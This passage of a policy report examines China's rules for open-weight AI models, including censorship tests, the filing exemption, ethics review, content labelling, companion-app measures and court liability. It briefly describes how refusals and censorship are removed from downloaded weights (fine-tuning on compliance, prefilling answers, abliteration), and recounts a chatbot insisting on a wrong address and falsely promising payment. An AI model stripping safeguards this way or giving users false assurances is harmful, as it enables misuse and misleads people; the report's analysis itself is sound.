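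The language of the question affects how much censorship tests find, though studies disagree about how much. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed on average with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Pan and Xu, who counted refusals, found that a model's origin mattered much more than the language of the question. In Liu and colleagues' tests, refusal rates rose for requests about China by 62 percentage points in English but by only about 20 in Chinese. Part of the reason is that in Chinese the models often avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by pointing the user to official channels. Such answers made up 23 percent of political responses in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so counting only refusals underestimates censorship in Chinese.

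### Whether censorship travels with the weights

A company can censor a chatbot through filters around the model or within the model itself, but only the second kind of censorship reaches people who download the weights. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1 running locally, beyond the company's filters, and put 10,030 prompts to six smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Two of the six were based on Meta's Llama. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the research as showing that R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to the distilled models, which suggests that at least part of it comes from training. Webster suspects that officials tolerate open releases partly because the models retain some political censorship wherever they run.

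This censorship is fairly easy to undo. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested two censored Qwen models on 90 questions with known factual answers. The models sometimes gave true information, so they had evidently learned the facts and then learned to withhold them. Several methods worked well at recovering the facts: leaving out the usual chat formatting, writing the first words of the answer for the model, showing it examples of frank answers, and fine-tuning it to be honest. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek R1.

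Fine-tuning can only bring back what a model once learned. If a developer removes all material on a subject from the training data, an outsider has to teach the model the facts from scratch.

### Why a test of the service says little about the released weights

The same technical property allows people to remove safeguards against dangerous uses. A model learns most of what it knows from its main training data. Later training teaches it to refuse certain requests but leaves much of that knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can therefore train the model further on examples of compliance until the refusals fade. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. UK AISI says that removing safeguards from open-weight models is quick and cheap.

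A user who wants frank answers about Chinese history and one who wants help with malware can start with similar methods to modify a model. This makes it hard for a developer to publish weights that others can uncensor but can't make dangerous.

Companies that file a chatbot in China test the model before anyone has tampered with it, so the results give some indication of how the unmodified weights behave. But the filing test leaves out cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also consists mainly of questions and answers, which can miss how a model behaves when given a task. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious questions but none of the tasks that required it to build an attack. The user monitoring that accompanies filing protects only the hosted service, and a developer may publish a different version of the model from the one it filed.

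Ajay Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) compared Kimi K3 as hosted by Moonshot, with the company's filter on, to the official weights run through another provider without such a filter. The model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so any difference between the results can't be attributed to the filter alone. A cleaner experiment would keep every other setting the same and test the model with the filter, without it, and after someone had deliberately trained the refusals away. The last test matters most for an open release, but the filing standard doesn't require it. CAISI didn't run it on GLM-5.2 either, and described its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

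## October 2025: The argument that China's rules are both open and safe

Yue Zhu and colleagues defended the Chinese system in a Policy Forum, a *Science* format for arguments about policy. Zhu teaches law at Tongji University, and some co-authors work for DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Zhang and colleagues. People inside these companies know how filing works in practice, while outsiders often have to guess. But few companies benefit more from a rule that lets developers publish weights without filing, so the paper's judgement that the system is safe needs independent support.

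The authors make one claim about China and another about the world. In China, they find, the rules have encouraged open-source innovation while keeping risks under control. Their reasoning about the rest of the world fits into a single dense sentence, which Xinhua quotes. It breaks down roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI is progressing quickly, and people may use it recklessly or maliciously.
2. Preventing this takes standards that national institutions and international bodies can enforce, and the world urgently needs such institutions.
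3. Countries can build them only through deep cooperation.
4. Deep cooperation has always needed openness and always will.
5. China's rules keep AI open, so they help bring about the enforcement that safety requires.

Zhu and colleagues state the first four steps almost outright. The fifth connects them to Chinese law, and Zhu told Xinhua that the Chinese framework could serve as a ready-made blueprint for global governance. Defenders of open models usually argue that the benefits are worth some risk. Zhu and colleagues treat openness as a way to reduce the risk, at least in the long run, which is harder to show.

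### The six pillars

| Pillar | Main legal basis | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source exemption | Article 2 of the Interim Measures, as Zhu and colleagues read it | The measures bind, but they never mention open source | A developer posts weights on GitHub or Hugging Face without filing |
| Research exemption | Article 2, which leaves out bodies that do not serve the public | Yes | A university retrains a downloaded Qwen model in its laboratory |
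| Fast adjudication in Internet Courts | Supreme People's Court provisions of 2018 | Judgments bind the parties; other courts need not follow them | A copyright suit over AI images of the superhero Ultraman |
| Stricter governance of AI use in research | Research-conduct guidelines and university rules | Mostly guidance | The science ministry tells researchers not to list AI as a co-author |
| Ethics review of high-risk work | Ministry measures of 2023 and 2026 | Yes, though penalties come from other laws | A committee reviews a system that makes medical decisions |
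| Staged introduction | Rules for each industry | Varies; for road tests, companies need official approval | A driverless taxi moves from a closed track to public roads |

Only ethics review and staged introduction could stop a dangerous system before it reaches the public. The exemptions remove a duty, and the Internet Courts, which sit in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou and hear most cases online, settle disputes after someone has suffered harm and sued. Quick judgments help developers learn what the law requires, but they come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

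Xinhua explains the pillar on "AI use in research" as a matter of research integrity, rather than of limits on dangerous AI experiments. An earlier article by Wang and colleagues, with Zhu as corresponding author, gives the example of a student who has AI write a dissertation. The question of whether this is misconduct came up in the drafting of China's law on academic degrees. A rule against it may be good for universities, but it doesn't affect whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

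Descriptions of the sixth pillar also differ. Xinhua describes companies introducing *products* gradually, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the government phasing in new *rules*. With driverless cars, the two happen together, since officials let a few cars onto the road and write national rules as they learn. With open-weight models, however, China has added rules gradually while developers have released each model all at once.

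### Who reviews AI research, and how

Ethics review is the pillar most likely to catch a dangerous system early, because it applies to research and development, before there is any service to file. China has had general ethics review rules since December 2023, covering research from animal experiments to algorithms. CSET published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). An institution that works on AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research touches sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, people with a background in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution.

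When Zhu and colleagues published their paper, a version specific to AI was still a draft. Ten government departments, led by the industry ministry, adopted it on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and announced it two weeks later. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls it a "trial guideline", which understates its legal force, since the measures took effect on the day of issue and Article 32 provides for investigations and penalties.

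Suppose a private company in Shanghai wants to develop a system that adjusts patients' insulin doses without asking a doctor. Under the measures, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates in full, the project would go through these steps:

1. **Application.** The project leader describes the algorithm, the data sources, the planned tests and the expected users, and submits a risk assessment with an emergency plan. The application goes to the company's committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee.
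2. **First review.** At least five members meet and consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. On controllability, they have to ask whether the system copes with extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation.
3. **Decision.** The committee has 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. The company may appeal within three working days, and if its grounds are sufficient the committee has seven working days to decide again.
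4. **Expert re-examination.** Because this kind of system is on an official list, the company must also apply to the provincial authorities. They convene at least five experts from outside the committee, who check whether the first review was lawful and reasonable. Their answer is due within another 30 days.
5. **Follow-up.** The committee makes the final decision and generally checks the project at least every six months. It can suspend or end the work if the risks change.

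Officially, this takes about two months, roughly as long as filing a chatbot in Beijing. Projects with risks no greater than those of daily life can use a simplified procedure with two reviewers, and most approved projects need follow-up only once a year.

The list of work that needs expert re-examination has three entries:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
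- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or steer "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

All three entries were already on the 2023 list of seven, alongside work such as altering the genes of human embryos. The 2026 measures did not add an entry for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for AI that might escape control. The third entry could cover an autonomous agent if someone intended to use it in a dangerous setting, but developers don't train general-purpose models for a particular setting.

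The 2026 changes mostly made review easier to obtain. In 2023 the government only encouraged institutions to explore shared review centres. Now a small company can pay a service centre to review its project, although the same centre cannot both review and re-examine a project. Geopolitechs says the measures require every company that develops AI to have a committee. That interpretation seems too broad, because Article 9 refers to the 2023 condition about sensitive research, and a company without a committee can use a service centre.

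Under the 2023 rules, listed work could skip expert re-examination if it already needed government approval that included ethical requirements. In a less noticed change, Article 26 of the 2026 measures explicitly extends this waiver to registration and filing under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. In its published explanation, the industry ministry presents the waiver as a way to reduce companies' burden.

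As a result, developers of open models might face a check that competitors with hosted chatbots avoid. A company that files its chatbot may be able to skip the expert panel, but one that only publishes weights has filed nothing. If its model can influence public opinion, a literal reading suggests that the company needs the panel's approval. The research exemption doesn't help, since the measures apply to universities and to research itself.

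If officials applied the measures this way, Zhu and colleagues would have a much better answer to what replaces filing. But the ministry's explanation doesn't mention open models, and most large developers also run a chatbot, so they could argue that the chatbot's filing covers the model. The experts would also be reviewing the model because of its influence on opinion. They might ask about pathogens or hacking, but the measures set no test for either. CSET's summary of the draft, in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says the committees must confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order. These are quite different things to check, and a company's own committee has commercial reasons not to check either thoroughly.

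Penalties are another weak point, because neither the 2023 rules nor the 2026 measures set their own fines. The 2023 rules list violations, such as forging an approval or starting listed work without one, and the 2026 measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes for the consequences. A developer that skipped the review would clearly have broken the measures, but the penalty would depend on which statute officials could apply.

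It is too early to judge how the ethics reviews work in practice. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the reasons. In an interview quoted by China Daily (2026), the mathematician Zeng Tieyong described the pilot as a move from broad principles to practical rules for particular industries. The pilot began a month after binding measures took effect, which suggests that many provinces had not yet worked out how to run the reviews.

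### What driverless cars can and cannot teach

Driverless cars are Xinhua's example of staged introduction, and they show the method at its best. Under joint rules that the industry, police and transport ministries issued in 2021, a company first tests its car in a closed area, then applies to test it on designated public roads. The car must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving on the planned routes, without a traffic violation or an at-fault accident, before it can carry passengers or goods on a trial basis. Wider commercial use can be considered only after these stages.

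Wang and colleagues class many of the rules in this field as "normative documents", the lowest of their four tiers of Chinese law. This low rank matters little to car companies in practice, because officials decide which cars may use the road. Local governments have also experimented with their own rules. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), Shenzhen has moved ahead with regulating autonomous driving, and Shanghai's AI rules even tolerate minor violations. Wang and colleagues regard this progression from local trials to national standards as a model for AI law in general.

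The model works for cars because each stage limits the damage. A faulty car can hit only what is on its route, bystanders will notice when it does, and officials can withdraw the permit the same day. Good performance over 1,000 kilometres is reasonable, though far from conclusive, evidence of how the car will perform over the next 1,000 on the same roads.

An open-weight release has none of these properties. If a researcher finds a few days later that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, there is no permit to withdraw, and anyone misusing the model has a strong reason to hide that they are doing so.

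Staging could still work if it came before publication. A developer could test the model internally, give outside experts access, offer a hosted version to a growing number of users, and then publish the weights only if no one had found anything alarming. Webster describes how Anthropic did part of this with its Mythos model: it first limited access to organisations it trusted so that they could strengthen their defences, and later developed a less capable version for the public. Moonshot also launched Kimi K3 before releasing its weights, but it had promised the release date in advance, so the release didn't depend on what anyone found in the meantime.

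None of the rules behind the six pillars requires such a sequence for language models, which is a pity because China already has officials who know how to run one.

### An exemption is weaker than a right

If Zhu and colleagues read Article 2 correctly, a developer that publishes weights under it does not have to file, but this does not mean the law protects the release.

Suppose a start-up publishes a model and an official calls the next day asking it to take the weights down. Article 2 would be a good answer if the official complained about a missing filing. It wouldn't answer a complaint about national security, because it only defines which activities the Interim Measures cover. The start-up could argue that ministries may not reduce its rights without a basis in higher law, but the government influences its access to computing power, office space and investment. Webster assumes that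 officials can stop a release "whether through legal or other means".

The exemption is also as easy to change as any other ministry rule. Pekingnology points out that the April 2023 draft had no clause exempting services not offered to the public, and that ministries added one within three months.

It also doesn't lift duties under other rules, such as the deepfake rules' requirement that companies file even if they only supply the technology. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that Baidu filed its Ernie model twice, once as the provider of a consumer app and once as "technology support" for business customers. If a company downloads weights and builds a chatbot on them, it isn't obvious why the publisher of the weights should never count as technical support. Zhu and colleagues' reading may well match what officials do now, but the text of the deepfake rules allows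 officials to change their approach.

Courts can also hold companies liable. In the Ultraman case, users of an image platform generated pictures of the character, and the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform partly responsible. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* explains that the platform had adapted an open model for particular uses and earned money from the results. This reasoning protects a developer that only publishes a model fairly well, but it protects the businesses that build on the model much less. Developers publish models mainly for those businesses to use, so they have to care about the businesses' risks too.

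Websites that host models also face growing attention. China Policy reports that the CAC's recurring campaigns to clean up online content now extend to open-source communities, and that Alibaba Cloud and several institutes are helping to draft a technical standard for platforms that host open models. A developer exempt from filing might still find that its host has become more careful about what it accepts.

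In spring 2025, Just Security concluded from such developments that the era of lightly governed open-source AI was ending. This conclusion was premature, since the strongest Chinese releases came afterwards. It looks more plausible after the ethics measures and export registration of 2026, though neither changed the filing exemption.

### Little about extreme risks

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) observed that few Chinese laws were aimed at frontier AI, as opposed to applications such as recommendation feeds and deepfakes. The six pillars do little to change this. Ethics review comes closest, because committees must consider controllability and emergency plans. A conscientious committee could use these headings to examine a model for loss of control, but a committee could also approve the same model after checking only that users have a stop button.

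The pillars also omit control of speech, the part of the system that officials enforce most thoroughly. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite other legal scholars who identify content safety as the common thread of China's binding AI rules. The omission makes the system look more open than it is for a person asking a chatbot about politics. It also understates what the system can do, since the filing test is China's best evidence that it can make developers measure a model's behaviour before launch.

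Zhu comes closest to replying in a paper with Zhang and colleagues, published a month after the one in *Science*, where they concede that current measures do little to prevent catastrophes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the existing pillars already keep risks under control. The two papers are consistent only if the *Science* paper is about ordinary risks, but its reference to "recklessness and misuse" through frontier AI suggests a wider claim.

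### Does openness lead to enforcement?

The step from openness to cooperation is the weakest in the argument about the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons without publishing the designs. They needed ways to check each other's compliance, which is a different kind of openness. Governments could likewise let foreign inspectors examine a closed model in a secure room. A serious agreement may well require such access, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to publish a model's weights.

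Even if published weights were necessary for cooperation, they might not be enough to produce it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Graylin and colleagues report that a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai attracted 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. They say it builds infrastructure and skills, mainly in developing countries. This is cooperation, and cheap Chinese models probably helped bring it about, but it is far from enforcing standards against reckless developers, and the country with the strongest models is not a member. The same open models also prompted the heads of two congressional committees to propose bans.

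Open release helps enforcement in one important way, by letting testers in rival countries examine the same model, as American and British officials did with GLM-5.2. If China and the United States ever negotiate thresholds for dangerous abilities, models that both can test will make it easier to agree on what those thresholds mean.

Releasing a model openly makes the later stages of enforcement much harder, because the developer cannot monitor or suspend other people's copies. Zhang and colleagues also list cutting off computing power as an emergency measure. This is more promising because the largest models need expensive hardware, which Webster says can cost up to millions of dollars for full capacity. Cloud companies could do some of the policing that developers no longer can, but this would not cover smaller models or anyone who owns enough chips.

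The argument also doesn't address a problem of timing. The proposed institutions will take years to build, and a rule adopted in 2030 could stop the release of a new model but not the use of one released in 2026.

A more modest version of the argument is stronger. Open models trail the best closed ones, so for now releasing them adds limited danger, while giving outsiders something to study and countries a reason to talk. Under this version, developers would stop publishing models once tests showed that one had exceeded an agreed limit. Someone would have to set that limit and test models against it before release, and China's exemption provides for neither.

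### Angela Zhang on lenient and changeable enforcement

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, had already offered a less flattering explanation of the same openness. Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that Chinese rules mainly help the industry, whereas most foreign commentators worried that they would hold it back. A law can have an effect by signalling what the state wants, even if officials rarely enforce it. The Interim Measures signalled to investors, local governments and courts that the state wanted generative AI to succeed, which helped them coordinate. In her view, these measures and various local AI laws do little to protect the Chinese public.

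Zhu's earlier article partly supports Angela Zhang. In it, Wang and colleagues write that local AI rules, including Shanghai's, typically repeat existing provisions and promote regional industry without creating new legal norms. This is close to what Zhang means by a law that sends a message.

Angela Zhang's account of enforcement is more damaging to the case for the Chinese system. As The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises it, Chinese regulators tend to give companies room to grow, then turn suddenly strict, then relax again. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, expanded freely for years until the government's antitrust campaign began in 2020. Zhang thinks the state and the companies need each other, so she doesn't see them as enemies. The state invests in the industry, buys from it, supplies it and regulates it. But a regulator with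 so many interests may not notice a problem, or may not want to, until it becomes politically embarrassing.

If this pattern holds for AI, China's system is less open than it seems, because a strict phase could end releases with little warning, and less safe, because that phase starts only after the damage. University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* reports her warning that by the time top policymakers grasp the full harm from AI, it may be too late to reverse it. Acting late is a bigger problem with published weights than it was with e-commerce, because a ban on a model leaves every existing copy in place, while regulators could still fine Alibaba in a late antitrust case and change how it treats merchants.

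Angela Zhang (2023) had also warned, in a newspaper column, that shielding large technology companies from accountability could entrench them and eventually stifle innovation. So far, competition has held up better than she feared, at least for models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are all much younger than Alibaba and can compete with it directly, partly because of open weights.

Defenders of the system, including Zhang Linghan, see its changeability as a strength. Zhu and Wei Wang's group make a similar case for passing legislation in phases, and the abstract given in HKU Law's *Wei Wang et al on Artificial Intelligence 'Law(s)' in China (AIRe)* (2025) calls for both flexibility and consistency across industries. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks China should have written a complete AI code in 2021, before chatbots were common. It is a weaker reply to Angela Zhang, who objects to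 enforcement that swings for political and economic reasons, not to officials revising their rules. Developers can't plan for those swings as they can for a published amendment.

Angela Zhang's three phases are a pattern from a few large companies over a few years, so they don't justify much confidence about whether or when a strict phase would come. The interests behind them are easier to establish. A government that wants its AI companies to win customers abroad has a reason to go easy on them, whether or not their models are safe. Zhang recommends more international dialogue and collaboration with China on safety. Zhu and colleagues do too, although they have a much higher opinion of the rules.

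According to Zhang and colleagues, the *Science* paper also acknowledges that the rules need work and calls for a consolidated AI law to make them clearer and more consistent. A developer about to publish a model currently has to work out whether it provides a service, whether it supports someone else's, whether an ethics panel must approve its research, and whether a filing for its chatbot makes that panel unnecessary. Four documents from different groups of agencies cover these questions, and none of them mentions model weights. A foreign government that adopted the rules as a ready-made blueprint would have to settle all of these questions itself. The two unofficial drafts of an AI law try to settle them for China. A statute could give developers a right to publish, which Article 2 does not, but it could equally require them to pass a test first.

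## 2025 and 2026: Labels, companion apps, courts and penalties

Chinese agencies police AI day to day through narrow rules, each aimed at a particular harm. The most visible rule requires labels on AI-generated content and took effect on 1 September 2025, after a run of convincing fakes. In one case, people cloned the voice of Lei Jun, who founded the phone and car maker Xiaomi, for videos in which he seemed to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules and to insult people. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

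China already required labels on deepfakes. According to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the new measures cover any information generated or synthesised with AI, whatever the technique. The accompanying mandatory standard even specifies the width of the watermark image.

### One video, from prompt to platform

The measures require a visible label, so that viewers know AI made what they are watching. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored inside the file, where other companies' software can read it.

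Suppose someone uses Jimeng, ByteDance's service for generating images and video, to make a clip of a flood that never happened, and then posts it on the video site Bilibili. Under the measures, which appear in English as China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the clip goes through these steps:

1. **Generation.** Jimeng puts a visible label on the opening frame and near the player. It also writes into the metadata that AI made the clip, which company provided the service, and a reference number.
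2. **Download.** The exported file has to keep the visible label. The user can ask for a copy without one, but Jimeng must first make the user responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of who received it for at least six months.
3. **Upload.** Bilibili checks the metadata. If it finds the hidden label, it tells viewers that the clip is AI-generated.
4. **Missing metadata.** If the hidden label is gone but the user admits that AI made the clip, Bilibili tells viewers it *might* be AI-generated. If the user admits nothing but Bilibili detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the clip as *suspected*. ETO AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* gives the wording for these two cases.

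This works well when everyone cooperates, because Bilibili can read the hidden label without having to judge whether the pictures look AI-generated. But a second user can easily remove both labels by recording the clip from a screen and cropping out the visible one. The new file's metadata won't mention Jimeng, so Bilibili has to rely on detection software. The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but officials can enforce this only if they find the people who do it.

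Open-weight models create a similar gap. The mandatory standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, defines a provider as someone who offers generation services to the public, including through a programming interface. When a person runs a downloaded video model at home, there is therefore no provider to add either label. The measures apply to that person only at upload, when users must declare AI content and the platform must check for it.

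Checking content when it is posted to a platform makes sense for fakes, because a fake video deceives nobody until it is shared. It would not work for malware or instructions for making a pathogen, because someone who misuses an open model to produce them doesn't need to post them on a site like Bilibili.

Platforms have also encouraged users to label AI content. Bilibili explained the rules to users through pop-ups, messages and videos, according to Yicai's *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*. In February 2026 Xiaohongshu, a social media app also known as Rednote, announced that it would limit the reach of AI posts that users had not labelled. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) links the decision to complaints about realistic videos from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 model. For people who post for a living, losing an audience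 is probably a more immediate worry than action by the regulator.

### Article 20: a task for the state

Article 20 was added to the Cybersecurity Law late in the drafting of its 2025 amendment, after some members of the legislature's Standing Committee, along with local governments and members of the public, asked for a provision on AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), the state will support basic research, training data, computing power and key technologies such as algorithms. It will also improve ethical norms and strengthen "risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision". The article's second paragraph supports using AI to defend networks.

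Article 20 places duties only on the state. It does not require developers to assess a model, report a dangerous ability or delay a release, and none of the amendment's new penalties refers to it. A company could publish the weights of an untested model without violating the article.

The article is more useful to ministries than to anyone hoping to hold a developer to account. The word "assessment" is broad enough for ministries to use it to argue for compulsory tests of frontier models, though they can choose not to.

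The amendment's changes to fines have a more direct effect. Under the old law, an ordinary network operator that failed to protect its systems faced a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The Law Library of Congress (2026) reports that the maximum is now 2 million yuan if the failure has grave consequences, such as a large data leak. An operator that fails to remove prohibited information can be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. These fines are for insecure networks and prohibited content, so a developer could give away a model that is very good at hacking without incurring either.

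### Companion apps and emotional dependence

In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI that imitates people and interacts with them emotionally. According to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), China already limited how long minors could play video games but had not applied such methods to AI before. The paper also finds that Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 percent showed signs of dependence on AI.

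The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) translates them and compares them with the draft.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate human traits and interact emotionally | Only *continuous* emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research fall outside |
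| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all such data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| User talks of self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | Provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to companionship services | No virtual relatives or partners at all; guardian must consent to other services for under-14s |
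| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and warnings; no such ban |
| Penalties | Mainly warnings and orders | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan, suspended registration or closure |

The training data change matters most to developers in general. Almost all train on users' conversations, which existing standards allow unless the user objects. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would soften the consent rule, because the rule would have badly hurt companies competing with foreign developers. The final version still restricts companion apps considerably, since people tell a companion about their health and other private matters.

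Besides forbidding certain content, the rules bar providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent, damaging their relationships with real people, or making replacing social life a goal of the service. Officials can easily check that an app shows the required reminder after two hours of continuous use, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a companion agrees with someone too often, especially when the company earns more from users who stay longer.

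If a user shows extreme emotion, the companion has to offer comfort and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the company also has to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft had called for a human to take over the conversation, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a sudden takeover could make a crisis worse for someone who thought the conversation was private. Calling a parent could also make the crisis worse if the parent is the reason for a teenager's distress. To know when to call, the company has to monitor intimate conversations.

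Every provider, whatever its size, must carry out a security assessment and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one. It must do both again after a major technical change, or once it has more than 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial offices review the reports every year, and app stores must check that a provider has completed its assessment and filing before they list its app. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that providers must also comply with the existing rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

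Large companies reacted before officials had punished anyone under the new rules. Tencent closed Yuanbao's companion service on 30 June, and Alibaba closed Qianwen's on 15 July. ByteDance gave users of Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, three months to move their data to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around AI characters. Roeingh describes users mourning companions they had talked to for years, some modelled on dead relatives, and some parents feeling relieved.

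The shutdowns show that a Chinese rule can change very large products within months, but they are weaker evidence that vulnerable users are safer. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the company "may" require age verification, and a minor can bypass the national ID system with someone else's ID. A lonely adult can also build a companion from downloaded model weights, without an assessment, a two-hour reminder or an emergency contact.

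The line between a companion and an ordinary chatbot remains unclear. Before the final text came out, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft standards at TC260, proposed three signs of emotional interaction, any two of which would be enough: the model actively recognises emotions, the result affects its answers, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. His test is more precise than the draft, but the measures now apply only if the interaction is "continuous", and the test does not specify how long it must last to qualify.

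Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin also criticise the definitions in their law-journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026). They propose adding users' mental condition to the test for vulnerability, which now depends too much on a single criterion. They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction could matter for open models, because a developer that publishes weights can't tell whether a user is lonely, suicidal or a child, while the company running the companion app may be able to find out.

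### Guidance on agents

The companion rules don't cover work assistants, so an agent that reads someone's email and books their travel is exempt unless it also offers continuous emotional interaction. Chinese authorities issued separate guidance on agents in 2026. According to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*, this guidance and the ethics and companion measures share the principle that AI should assist people without harming, deceiving or exploiting them. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* treats the guidance as another example of China's preference for small, targeted rules.

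A careful company can learn from guidance what officials expect, but guidance doesn't impose the kind of duty that the July measures impose on companion apps. An agent can also make different mistakes from a chatbot, such as deleting a company's customer records. A label wouldn't help in that case, and the company would want to know who has to pay for the loss.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Since September 2026, judges have had national guidance on that question in a 24-article opinion from the Supreme People's Court. The opinion makes ordinary fault the general basis of liability for harm caused by AI, so the person suing usually has to prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a law sets a different test for that kind of harm. Zhao explains that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. Dang (2026) reports in *China's top court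 says it treats AI cases with care* that the court's president, Zhang Jun, had told the legislature in March that courts were allowing a "margin for error" in new technology.

A Hangzhou case shows how a fault test works in practice. In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him the wrong address for a campus. When he challenged it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost in January 2026.

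The court treated the chatbot as a service, so product liability did not apply and the user had to show fault. It also held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise on its own behalf.

In *Product Liability and Safety*, Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) describe a three-part duty of care in the judgment. The provider has a strict duty to keep out legally prohibited content. For ordinary mistakes, it must warn users clearly about the model's limits and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. A company that has done both is not liable merely because its model got an address wrong. This matches the Interim Measures, which dropped the requirement that output be true in 2023 but kept the bans on political content.

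Stricter liability rules apply to cars and robots because they are products. Under China's Civil Code, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The opinion also covers accidents involving both a vehicle defect and driver fault, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). The difference makes sense for physical injuries, but it could be odd to apply different rules to the same language model's bad instructions depending on whether they come through a screen or a household robot.

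For software, judges must consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the company did to prevent harm, and how far each party could foresee and control the danger. Greater autonomy points towards a heavier duty of care, since a company that lets an agent act without approval should expect it to make mistakes sometimes. But autonomy also makes a particular mistake harder to foresee. The developer of an open-weight model has an even stronger defence, since it can't control how others use its model. A judge could reply that the developer knew this when it published the weights and should have tested the model more carefully beforehand. The opinion requires judges to consider the difference between open and closed models, but it doesn't specify which of these arguments they should accept.

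The fault test could also give some legal weight to China's voluntary safety guidance. If someone used a model in an attack and a victim sued the model's developer, the victim could cite TC260's framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though this argument is only a possibility so far. The victim would still have to trace the attack to the model and show that better precautions would have prevented it, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Zhao notes that judges may require developers to produce training records in copyright cases. If courts extended this to other claims, it would ease part of the victim's burden.

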